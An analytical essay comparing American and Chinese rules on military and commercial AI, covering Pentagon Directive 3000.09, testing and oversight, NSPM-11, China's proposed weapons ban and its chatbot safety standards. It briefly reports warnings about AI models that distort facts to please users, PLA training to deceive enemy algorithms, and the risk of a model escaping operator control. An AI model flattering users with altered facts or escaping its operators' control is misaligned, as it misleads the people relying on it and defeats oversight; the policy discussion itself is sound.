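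PLA Daily discusses technical faults quite openly. It writes about fabricated data and, as Liu reported in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, has warned about AI models that alter facts to suit the user's biases. Yet Lim found no article that connected the purges to false reports and the false reports to military AI. Officers may have missed the connection, or they may see it but be unable to print it because that would mean blaming Xi's own campaign.

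## The view that restraint is an advantage

When officers cannot report that a system gives bad advice, their commanders keep relying on it. Some American officials and analysts think more broadly that well-made restraints help the military that follows them, because rules on testing, training and lawful use give it weapons that work and willing partners. Those who also believe that China has weaker safeguards tend to see that as a disadvantage for China.

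Kathleen Hicks, deputy defence secretary under President Biden, publicly argued for years that restraint is an advantage. In a 2023 opinion article, *What the Pentagon Thinks About Artificial Intelligence*, she wrote that the United States intended to win its competition with China "not in spite of our values, but because of them". She later said that America led in AI because of its "free and open society, committed to responsible-use values and ideals", according to Nextgov's *Pentagon official says US values will outcompete Beijing in AI* (2024). But a free society may produce good AI for reasons unrelated to the Pentagon's rules, so the argument is stronger when it explains how a particular restraint helps.

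### Testing and review

Testing can reveal a weapon's faults before an enemy does. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, gives the example of the Switchblade, a drone costing about $100,000 that circles until it finds a target. It was the main purchase of Replicator, a Biden-era programme to field thousands of autonomous systems quickly. The Switchblade performed poorly in Ukraine because limited early testing had left it unprepared for the heavy jamming there.

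Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, also describes how testing delayed THAAD, a missile defence system. The Pentagon ordered it in 1992, but it failed tests for years, which the manufacturer blamed on rushed development and poor quality control. Forces didn't receive the first system until 2008, but an interceptor that missed its targets would not have protected them in the meantime. THAAD now protects American troops in the Middle East. Testing doesn't guarantee success, however. The Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, was cleared for operations in 2019 after six years of development and assessment, and accidents grounded the fleet a year later.

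Design limits can also keep a weapon from damaging the wrong target. Paul Scharre led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. His *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (CNAS, 2026) compares two cyber weapons. Stuxnet, which attacked Iranian centrifuges, spread to computers in 150 countries, but built-in safeguards prevented collateral damage. Russia's NotPetya, which had no such safeguards, escaped from its Ukrainian targets in 2017 and caused $10 billion in damage worldwide. The comparison shows that safeguards protect bystanders, but it is weaker evidence that they help the attacker, because Scharre does not show what harm NotPetya's spread did to Russia.

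Ukraine is the best counterexample to this view. Steckler found that Ukraine had cut approval times for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told him, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." India also gained a short-term advantage by deploying its Akashteer air-defence system in 2024 before it had finished writing the procedures, according to Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline*.

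Long testing is therefore worthwhile mainly when failure would have serious consequences. Steckler thinks that field trials by soldiers may be enough for cheap drones with narrow tasks, but that systems capable of complex operations need closer scrutiny. The Pentagon has less capacity for that scrutiny since a May 2025 memorandum cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74 per cent and budget by 80 per cent. Two former directors of testing warned that troops could receive "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most".

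### Trust among commanders

The people who are supposed to use a weapon also have to trust it. In 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. People were in the loop both times, but automation had left them with little understanding of what the system was doing. After the second incident, Scharre writes, the military effectively took the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq.

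Something similar happened with AI in 2024, when the US Navy was fighting Yemen's Houthi forces. A defence official told Steckler that a warship's captain had postponed an AI-based software update because he was unsure about using it in combat. Steckler blames a lack of doctrine and training. Developing doctrine and training crews would have taken time, but the captain might then have accepted the update.

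Hicks put the point more generally in October 2024, when she said that AI is useful only where people trust it and it deserves their trust. She wanted the military to adopt AI "not just rapidly, but also responsibly", according to the Defense Department's *Hicks Highlights DOD's Commitment to Responsible AI Use*.

Commanders can trust an AI system too much. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. Rules that reassured every commander could make this worse, so a useful restraint also has to help people recognise when to doubt the system. That is easier for some systems than for others. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, explains that operators can in principle check whether software has identified an enemy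 vehicle correctly, and retrain it if it has not. Trust is harder to establish when a language model analyses intelligence or helps to plan an operation.

### Allies

Hicks wrote that American values are one reason the United States has "so many capable allies and partners". This argument might extend to AI. An ally may share less drone footage for an American targeting system if it does not know or accept the rules under which American forces use the system. If the system picked a target using that footage and hit a hospital, the ally's government would have to explain its part in the attack to its own voters.

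Allies have shown some interest in those rules. Hicks said in 2024 that allied governments were using the Pentagon's guidance and software for responsible AI, and that almost 60 countries had endorsed a 2023 U.S. declaration on military AI. But signing a declaration is much easier than sharing intelligence, and enthusiasm for common rules may be fading. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed a document at a 2024 summit in Seoul, but only 35 of 85 participants signed a later one, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

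The United States clearly benefits from allies. Steckler reports that a Ukrainian drone maker, working with a British-based partner, beat its American competitors in the first phase of a Pentagon contest worth over $1 billion. But Ukraine has strong reasons to work with the Pentagon whatever the Pentagon's rules on AI. Better evidence would be an ally that shared or withheld data because of those rules, and Hicks's article gives no such example.

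### Engineers and companies

The Pentagon needs companies' cooperation more than it did when it designed most of its own technology. In his assessment of NSPM-11 in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, former chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency, noted that the government depends on AI that it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from".

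Hicks claimed in 2023 that a growing number of technology firms wanted to work with the Pentagon because they shared its values. Later events give some indirect support to the idea that limits matter to engineers. Steckler reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind faced criticism and resignations after signing Pentagon contracts without the guardrails Anthropic had demanded. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy under Biden, asked how the United States would benefit from losing "the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies".

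Yet OpenAI and Google did sign, and Google had already lifted its ban on AI for weapons in 2025. The Pentagon can usually find another supplier, and NSPM-11 directs agencies to bring in several competing firms so that they don't depend on one. The military may lose some good engineers because of looser limits, but a few resignations do not show that it ends up with worse AI as a result.

A promise of limits will attract engineers only if they believe it will last. Horowitz thought NSPM-11's language on human accountability was sound and largely continued Biden's policy, but he doubted that people would trust the Trump White House to carry it out. Nguyen wanted Congress to write the memorandum's ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law, which would turn it into "a clear, credible commitment". A company would then have less reason to demand the same limit in its contract.

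### China as a reason to drop American rules

Critics of the Pentagon also argue that a rival's supposed lack of scruples gives American officials and companies an excuse to drop rules they already dislike. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI companies and some AI safety organisations of using "a purported AI arms race" to justify lower safety standards for military AI. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* makes a similar charge about the Pentagon's cuts to oversight, which supporters of the cuts say are necessary to stay ahead of China.

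Some people who warn about China stand to gain from looser rules. The Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy organisation, quotes Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, as saying that "the West has empirically lost deterrence" against China because of excessive regulation and bureaucracy. Palantir sells software to the Pentagon, which is a reason to check his claim but does not make it false.

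The most direct evidence is the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, which it revised in April 2026 without telling the public. Bloomberg obtained the text, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new version describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, whereas at present a person starts it. One reason given is that the speed of war and adversaries' advances in AI may "require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

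This shows that officials cite rivals when they consider loosening human control, but not that they invented the threat. The quoted passage is also about what adversaries can do, not about their ethics. The same revision added material on reducing civilian harm, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

Steckler writes that Chinese drones make up more than 80 per cent of the world market, and that China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt enemy data and exploit weaknesses in enemy algorithms. Such threats can be politically useful, but the United States would have to deal with both even if no contractor profited from pointing them out. Neither is a reason to drop every rule. If Chinese soldiers are learning to fool American AI, the Pentagon has more reason to test its systems against deception.

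Scharre also disputes the premise that ethics is the reason the Pentagon is slow to adopt AI. He wants it to move faster, but he blames the delay on bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military cultures that resist change. Steckler partly disagrees. He counts testing and human oversight among eight barriers to adoption, but he would modernise them rather than remove them.

### Restraints that make weapons work and restraints that forbid them

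Scharre says that militaries need rules because they want their weapons to work as intended, "not because autonomy is inherently illegal or unethical." Even someone who cares only about winning could accept this argument. But because it rests only on whether weapons work, it does not support a rule against a weapon that does.

The restraints that improve reliability include realistic testing, operator training, attempts by a military's own staff to fool its systems, and the ability to shut down a system that malfunctions. The Pentagon has kept or added some of these even as Hegseth has pushed for speed. Rules that took effect in September 2026 treat AI-written code as unverified and require a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Later that month, Hegseth ordered faster approval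 of defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish their weapons reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and that the services may not repeat a safety review unless a system change creates new risk.

Much of Directive 3000.09 also fits this view. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the 2023 revision made approval easier, because project managers could now see which criteria they had to meet. Mary Wareham, a campaigner against autonomous weapons, concluded that it was "not a policy of self-restraint".

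Other restraints forbid a use even if it is effective. They include a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people, a contract term against mass surveillance, and treaties such as the one on blinding lasers. Campaigners want more such restraints. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) urges governments to strengthen safeguards for civilians. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that Congress set a minimum time for decisions on autonomous lethal attacks. The delay might expose some mistakes, but it would also slow correct decisions.

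Some restraints both help and hinder military operations. A person who approves each attack may notice that the target is a school bus, but may also take so long that a real missile launcher gets away. Steckler reports that American pilots waited about five minutes for clearance to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, but up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. The law of armed conflict also has both effects. The principle of distinction makes forces check that they have the right target, while the principle of proportionality can forbid an attack even when they do.

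Defenders of bans can reply that the weapons they want to forbid are not yet effective. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions may be unreliable in unfamiliar settings and cause unexpected escalation, which would hurt the military using them. But this reply weakens as the technology improves. Scharre himself considers a total ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic because militaries have strong incentives to build them, according to a summary of his interview with Luisa Rodriguez.

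A ban on an effective weapon could still benefit a state overall if it won over enough allies and engineers, many of whom care about moral limits as well as reliability. There is little evidence for this, and nobody has measured whether the gain would outweigh the lost military capability. A state may also have good reason to accept that loss. Hicks wrote that the Pentagon does not use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people". The objections to those uses would hold even if some of them worked very well.

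## Whether China's rules on autonomous weapons are weaker

The Pentagon publishes its main policy on autonomous weapons. China has published diplomatic papers about such weapons, but no known rules for its own forces. The published American rules are therefore stronger than anything China has published, but it is hard to show that the PLA works under weaker rules, because it may have some that it keeps secret.

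### What the Pentagon counts as an autonomous weapon

Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense reissued on 25 January 2023, classifies weapons by who or what selects the target. The 2012 version described autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, select targets without further intervention by a "human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The 2023 version drops the word "human", but this makes no difference because it defines an operator as a person.

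The Pentagon calls an autonomous weapon "operator-supervised" if a person watches it and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find, track and rank possible targets and time the shot.

The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can select a single target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. A missile sent after the tanks a pilot has just seen on a road is therefore semi-autonomous, while a missile sent to find any tank of the same model is autonomous.

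Besides cyber capabilities, the directive excludes mines, unarmed vehicles and any system that is not a weapon. Software that recommends targets to a headquarters may not count as a weapon, in which case the directive would not cover it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours the smaller change of tightening the existing categories, because people routinely confuse them.

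### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. Commanders and operators can exercise their judgment before launch. A commander who knows what a weapon attacks, checks the area for civilians and sets a time limit has made a judgment about the use of force, even if the weapon later selects which truck to hit.

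The directive does not define "appropriate". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists the lack of a clear definition as a weakness that senators were trying to fix. There is a case for leaving the word open, because a ship's gun that shoots at incoming missiles needs less supervision than a drone over a city. But if two officials disagreed about whether a weapon complies, the text would not settle the matter.

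Other requirements are more concrete:

- The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator for input.
- Its controls must show trained operators what the machine will do and how to switch its functions on and off.
- The armed services must test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy that adapts.
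- Anyone who authorises or operates it must follow the law of armed conflict, applicable treaties and the rules of engagement.

The Pentagon does not expect these measures to remove all risk. The directive's goal is to reduce the probability of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which rules out making a weapon safe by never letting it fire. A drone could comply with the rules if it found and destroyed the intended kind of target without any further human involvement, but it would break them if it kept searching for targets after its time limit.

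### Senior review, exemptions and the waiver

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer. They need approval again before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research.

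At the development stage, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that a preliminary legal review is complete. Before fielding, they look for evidence from tests and training, a finished legal review and a plan to monitor the weapon in use. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. If a service wins approval for a drone that attacks radars, for example, it has to go back to the same officials before giving the drone software for attacking trucks.

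The senior review does not apply to four kinds of weapon:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

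The two defensive exemptions cover only weapons that attack "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. They suit a gun that shoots down missiles or drones, because waiting for three officials to approve the weapon would leave a crew exposed for longer.

Exempt weapons still go through the Pentagon's ordinary approvals, which Hegseth has been speeding up for defences against drones. Under his memorandum of 28 September 2026, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov. The memorandum also makes requests harder to refuse. Officials who reject one must sign an explanation, and they are to grant interim approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. The rules on how forces use these defences did not change.

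The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need" if one of the officials responsible for the review requests it. The directive neither defines urgent need nor limits how long a waiver lasts. The waiver does not cover the rule on human judgment or the services' separate duty to carry out legal reviews. In a war, the Pentagon could therefore skip the senior review quickly and lawfully, but it would still formally have to meet the other requirements.

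The directive does not require the Pentagon to publish its approvals, refusals or waivers. Outsiders can read the procedure but cannot easily tell whether it has ever blocked a weapon.

### The 2020 principles in practice

The directive also requires AI in weapons to follow five ethical principles that the defense secretary adopted on 21 February 2020. The "responsible" principle requires personnel to use appropriate judgment and care and to remain responsible for what the AI does. The "equitable" principle calls for deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias, and the "traceable" principle calls for staff who understand the technology and can audit it. "Reliable" AI has well-defined uses and is tested throughout its life. "Governable" AI can be disengaged or switched off when it behaves in unintended ways, so a weapon its operators could not stop would be hard to reconcile with the principles.

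The Pentagon turned the principles into six "tenets" of responsible AI in a 2021 memorandum, followed by an implementation plan in 2022. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on how far the department had carried these out. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports the GAO's finding that the department had not completed 29 of the plan's 64 efforts as of April 2026. The responsible office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and a council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

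GAO also surveyed officials working on ten AI projects, including automatic target recognition. Four said that their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said that the tenets came in a memo and were "not a department instruction".

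Ten projects are a small sample. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* says the department had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026. Most of the ten teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. Still, the survey shows that a published American principle may have little effect on the people building a system. No public auditor reports on Chinese military AI, so the survey cannot show whether the PLA does better.

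### The revision ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews after that. By early December 2026, no revised directive had appeared publicly, and there were no known reports that the Pentagon had issued one. The 2023 text was still the latest public version, so there was no revision to compare it with.

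A revision may exist without being public. NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex, and the Pentagon did not publish the targeting doctrine it revised in April 2026, though the doctrine was unclassified. According to NDTV, only the 2018 edition was available to the public. The new edition called for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions involving AI but did not supply them. American rules on military AI are thus partly hidden too, though far less so than China's.

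NSPM-11's instructions could lead to either a looser or a stricter directive. They tell agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could mean fewer reviews, but they also require AI systems to be controllable, properly tested and respectful of the chain of command. The memorandum claims that America's competitors use autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties" but offers no evidence.

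The order for yearly reviews makes the policy less stable, since the 2012 version lasted more than ten years. NSPM-11 also rescinds President Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum-25 and its associated guidance.

Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to keep it informed about autonomous weapons. The annual defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. The act for 2025 requires regular reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither requirement gives Congress a veto or guarantees that the public will learn what the committees are told.

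A bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting on 10 June 2026 would go further. According to the Arms Control Association, it would write both the senior review and the rule on human judgment into law, and specify what human judgment requires, including a way for operators to intervene, a manual fallback and records of how the system selected its targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a record of failures and near misses, and could not let AI make the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The bill also urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so its supporters were not trying to keep autonomous weapons out of the armed forces.

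The bill had not become law by late November. The House narrowly passed its version of the defence act in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version that month to protest the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that negotiators were still working on a final text. A president might ignore even a statute, though Congress could respond by cutting funds or holding hearings.

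### China's definition of an "unacceptable" weapon

China has set out its position in papers for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. In the first of the main ones, from April 2018, its diplomats proposed that the talks concentrate on fully autonomous lethal weapons, which they described by five traits:

1. **Lethality:** the weapon carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
2. **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
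3. **Impossibility of termination:** once it starts, nobody can stop it.
4. **Indiscriminate effect:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
5. **Evolution:** it learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

At the same talks, China said it wanted a treaty to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It did not propose to ban their development, so a state could have built and stored such weapons without breaking the treaty.

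In its December 2021 paper on military AI in general, China appealed to common values and national norms and asked states to keep weapons under human control, follow the law of armed conflict and avoid immature technology that could do serious harm. It also recommended different levels of regulation for different kinds of system. These requests cover far more weapons than the five traits do, but China did not explain how states should carry them out or how anyone would check that they had.

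In 2022 China combined the two approaches by dividing autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. It proposed banning the unacceptable weapons, which it defined by the same five traits. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must remain under human control, people must be able to suspend it at any time, and its use must respect distinction, proportionality and precaution.

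The ban would cover almost nothing, because a weapon has to show all five traits at once. An ordinary anti-personnel mine kills without human involvement, cannot be called back and does not distinguish a soldier from a child, but it would fall outside the definition because it does not learn. Most drones would also fall outside it if the manufacturer added a way to stop them or programmed them to attack only certain targets. China also described its list as non-exhaustive, which leaves room to argue that a weapon needs still more traits before it becomes unacceptable.

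Armed forces have little reason to want a weapon with all five characteristics, because a commander gains nothing from a drone that attacks friend and foe alike, ignores orders to stop and develops unplanned abilities. The law of armed conflict already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so the proposed ban would add little for a state that obeys that law.

China's approach has some advantages. States may be able to agree on a narrow ban when a broad one would fail. China also supports a treaty in some form, while the United States opposes binding commitments. China's conditions for acceptable weapons are demanding too. One is that people must be able to suspend a weapon at any time. Read literally, this is stricter than anything in Directive 3000.09, which allows the Pentagon to approve autonomous weapons that no operator supervises.

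China has not explained what should happen to a weapon that fits neither its "acceptable" nor its "unacceptable" category. The papers are proposals to other governments and place no requirements on PLA officers.

### What is public about the PLA's own rules

As of early December 2026, the PLA had no known published regulation on autonomous weapons or military AI. Some of its general rules on equipment must affect AI weapons. New regulations on military equipment took effect in 2021 and new rules on testing it in 2022, but state media published only summaries, which do not specify who approves an autonomous weapon, what tests it has to pass or whether a person must authorise its attacks.

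The PLA may have some internal limits on autonomous weapons. RAND's Chinese sources indicated that its armed ground robots need a person's permission to use lethal force. If so, the requirement could come from a written regulation, a design choice or a local instruction.

NSCAI could not tell in 2021 whether China had procedures for autonomous weapons, and outsiders still cannot. The PLA probably has some relevant rules, because it writes detailed regulations on many subjects and any army that wants to control its weapons has practical reasons to write some for AI. But those rules may cover reliability, secrecy or who may give orders rather than the protection of civilians.

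### A swarm under both sets of rules

Suppose an army wants to buy a swarm of twenty loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area and dive onto a target. After launch, each drone uses a camera to look for military vehicles, then chooses one and attacks it. The software does not change during flight. An operator can call the swarm off by radio, unless the enemy jams the signal.

Under the American directive, whether the swarm needs senior review depends first on what the operator selects. If a scout has found a column of twelve trucks and the operator sends the swarm to destroy that column, the trucks are a specific target group. The swarm would then be semi-autonomous and would not need the review, provided it had no other mode. If the operator draws a box on a map and the swarm may attack any military truck inside it, the weapon is autonomous. The defensive exemptions do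 not apply because the swarm is meant for attacks on enemy territory.

The autonomous version would need approval from the senior officials before development and again before fielding. They would have to consider whether the camera can tell an army truck from a farmer's, and whether the tests included mud, smoke and decoys. Lawyers would review the weapon separately. If the officials approved it, a commander could use it without anyone confirming each target, but would have to choose a time and place where the attack would be lawful.

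Jamming would not make the swarm illegal under the directive. Munitions that could no longer keep to the commander's limits on time and area would have to end the attack or get new instructions. Jamming would block those instructions, so the designers would need to make these munitions crash harmlessly or disarm themselves.

The ban proposed in China's 2022 paper would not cover the swarm, because the swarm has at most two of the five traits. It is lethal, and it is arguably autonomous in China's sense, since nobody intervenes between launch and impact. But it attacks only vehicles it identifies as military, an operator can normally stop it, and it does not learn in flight.

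The swarm would not clearly be acceptable either. Once the enemy jams the radio, people cannot suspend the swarm, so it may fail the condition that an acceptable weapon can be suspended at any time. It would still have too few traits to count as unacceptable. Whether the PLA could field it would then depend on China's duty under Article 36 to check that the weapon is lawful, and on unpublished rules. Those rules might forbid the swarm entirely, require the Central Military Commission's approval or leave the decision to a much more junior officer.

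The American rules also permit the swarm, but they add a known procedure in which named offices have to answer certain questions and approve the swarm.

### Coverage, reach, enforcement and withdrawal

The table compares what was public in early December 2026.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| What do the rules cover? | Most autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but not cyber weapons, mines or software that is not part of a weapon | The proposed ban covers only weapons with all five traits; broader appeals for human control lack detail |
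| Whom do they bind? | The Pentagon and the armed forces | Nobody, since the papers are proposals; PLA rules are unpublished |
| Who enforces them? | Senior Pentagon officials, with some reporting to Congress | No known body for autonomous weapons; the Central Military Commission controls the PLA |
| Who can withdraw them? | The Pentagon's leaders or the president, as long as Congress has not put the rules into law | The government can change its diplomatic position, and the Commission can change PLA regulations |

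The United States is clearly ahead of China in what its published rules cover and whom they bind, but less so in enforcement. The officials who approve weapons work for the same secretary who wants them fielded quickly, and the testing office that should give those officials independent evidence has lost most of its staff. But GAO can question the Pentagon and publish the answers, even embarrassing ones, and nobody outside the PLA is known to do the same in China.

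Despite their different political systems, both China and the United States let a few people at the top of government loosen or withdraw the rules on autonomous weapons without asking a court or legislature. That would change in the United States if the Senate committee's provisions became law.

The evidence does not show that China has no rules on autonomous weapons, or that it has secret rules as strict as the Pentagon's. If a PLA approval procedure leaked, it could change the comparison in either direction. Until then, secrecy is itself a weakness in China's restraints, because nobody outside the PLA can object when an officer breaks a rule or the Commission drops it. The Pentagon's unpublished targeting doctrine has some of the same weakness, but reporters obtained it within months and asked the Pentagon to explain it.

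## Whether China's rules on commercial AI are weaker

On paper, China regulates consumer AI more strictly than the United States does. A Chinese company must satisfy regulators before it releases a chatbot, while an American company can usually release one without approval and answer for any harm afterwards. The claim that China restrains consumer AI less is therefore hard to defend, although many of its rules protect the Party's control of speech more than they protect users.

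### How a chatbot reaches the Chinese public

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, wrote most of the rules, often together with other ministries. It has tended to add a new set for each new technology. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists three earlier sets that still apply:

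- Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to file their algorithms with the regulator and tell users about them.
- Rules on "deep synthesis", or synthetic media, in force since January 2023, require labels and checks on users' real identities.
- The generative AI measures, in force since August 2023, make companies responsible for their training data, for moderating what their models produce and for handling complaints.

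One chatbot can fall under all three. If the chatbot could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must also get a security assessment and file the service. The company tests its own model and applies through the local branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and the national office completes the filing. A company that builds an app on somebody else's filed model only has to register the app locally. Under the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), both kinds of app must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

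China's cyber police call "filing" an admission procedure, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*, though the word suggests a formality. They add that it does not prove a service is safe.

The generative AI measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory can train and study a model without filing it, and a bank can let its own staff use one.

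### What a model has to pass

The tests come from a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, includes most of the thresholds. The standard is formally a recommendation, but its introduction ties it to filing and registration, so companies have good reason to follow it.

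It lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, or promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, and five are commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets. Seven concern other people's rights, including their health, privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, matter mainly for sensitive services such as medical information.

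| What the company checks | Question bank | Sample | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | None | Random sample, size not fixed | Reject the source if over 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy" |
| Answers across the 31 risks | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% free of every risk |
| Questions the model must refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
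| Questions the model must not refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

A model could give unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 sampled questions and still pass. The sample of 1,000 comes from the February 2024 technical document on which the drafters based the standard. That document also gives the samples and thresholds for refusals, and Tech Jack Solutions, a commercial guide to the rules, gives the same figures for the current standard.

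A company cannot pass by making its model refuse every political question, because the questions the model must not refuse include at least 20 on each of several subjects, such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". The model therefore has to discuss the political system without saying anything the other tests forbid. The standard also calls for companies to suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy material, which restrains the public rather than the company.

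Other provisions protect users directly. Companies need people's consent before they train on personal information. Users must be able to stop a company from training on what they type. If the opt-out is a menu option, it should take no more than four clicks to reach.

However, the standard's list of 31 risks doesn't explicitly include a model helping somebody build a biological weapon or escaping its operator's control. A general item on prohibited content might cover help with weapons, but the standard doesn't set a test for it. American states have begun to write rules for these dangers.

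CSET's translators doubt how enforceable the stricter requirements are, given the "cutthroat competition" among Chinese AI companies. Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek also helped draft the standard. Their involvement may have made the tests more practical, but it also gave companies a say in how hard the tests would be.

### Labels and ethics review

Since 1 September 2025, Chinese services have had to label AI-generated content in two ways. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* explains that one label must be visible to people, such as a watermark, and the other must be in the file's metadata, where software can read it. California has similar transparency laws, but they apply to AI providers with more than a million monthly users or visitors, and they also require those providers to offer the public a free detection tool. Both sets of rules help people recognise fakes, and the Chinese rules also help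 the authorities trace them.

Ethics review reaches further back, into research. Under trial measures that Chinese regulators issued in March 2026, universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies must set up ethics committees if their AI work carries ethical risks. Han Kun (2026), a Chinese law firm, explains that three kinds of work also need a second review by outside experts:

- systems that join people and machines and strongly affect emotions or health;
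- models that can guide public opinion;
- highly autonomous decision systems for safety-critical settings.

A company can skip the second review if it has already filed the system under the earlier rules and that process included an ethics review. The committees also belong to the institutions whose work they judge, which limits their independence.

### American law without a general statute

Congress had not passed a general AI law by 1 December 2026, but older federal laws apply to AI companies as well as others. For example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and companies need a parent's consent to collect personal data online from children under 13.

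US federal arrangements specific to AI are mostly voluntary. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press headlined its report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). No court can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding".

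States have filled part of the gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. Illinois's laws are narrower. One from 2025 bars companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional, and another restricts employers' discriminatory uses of AI.

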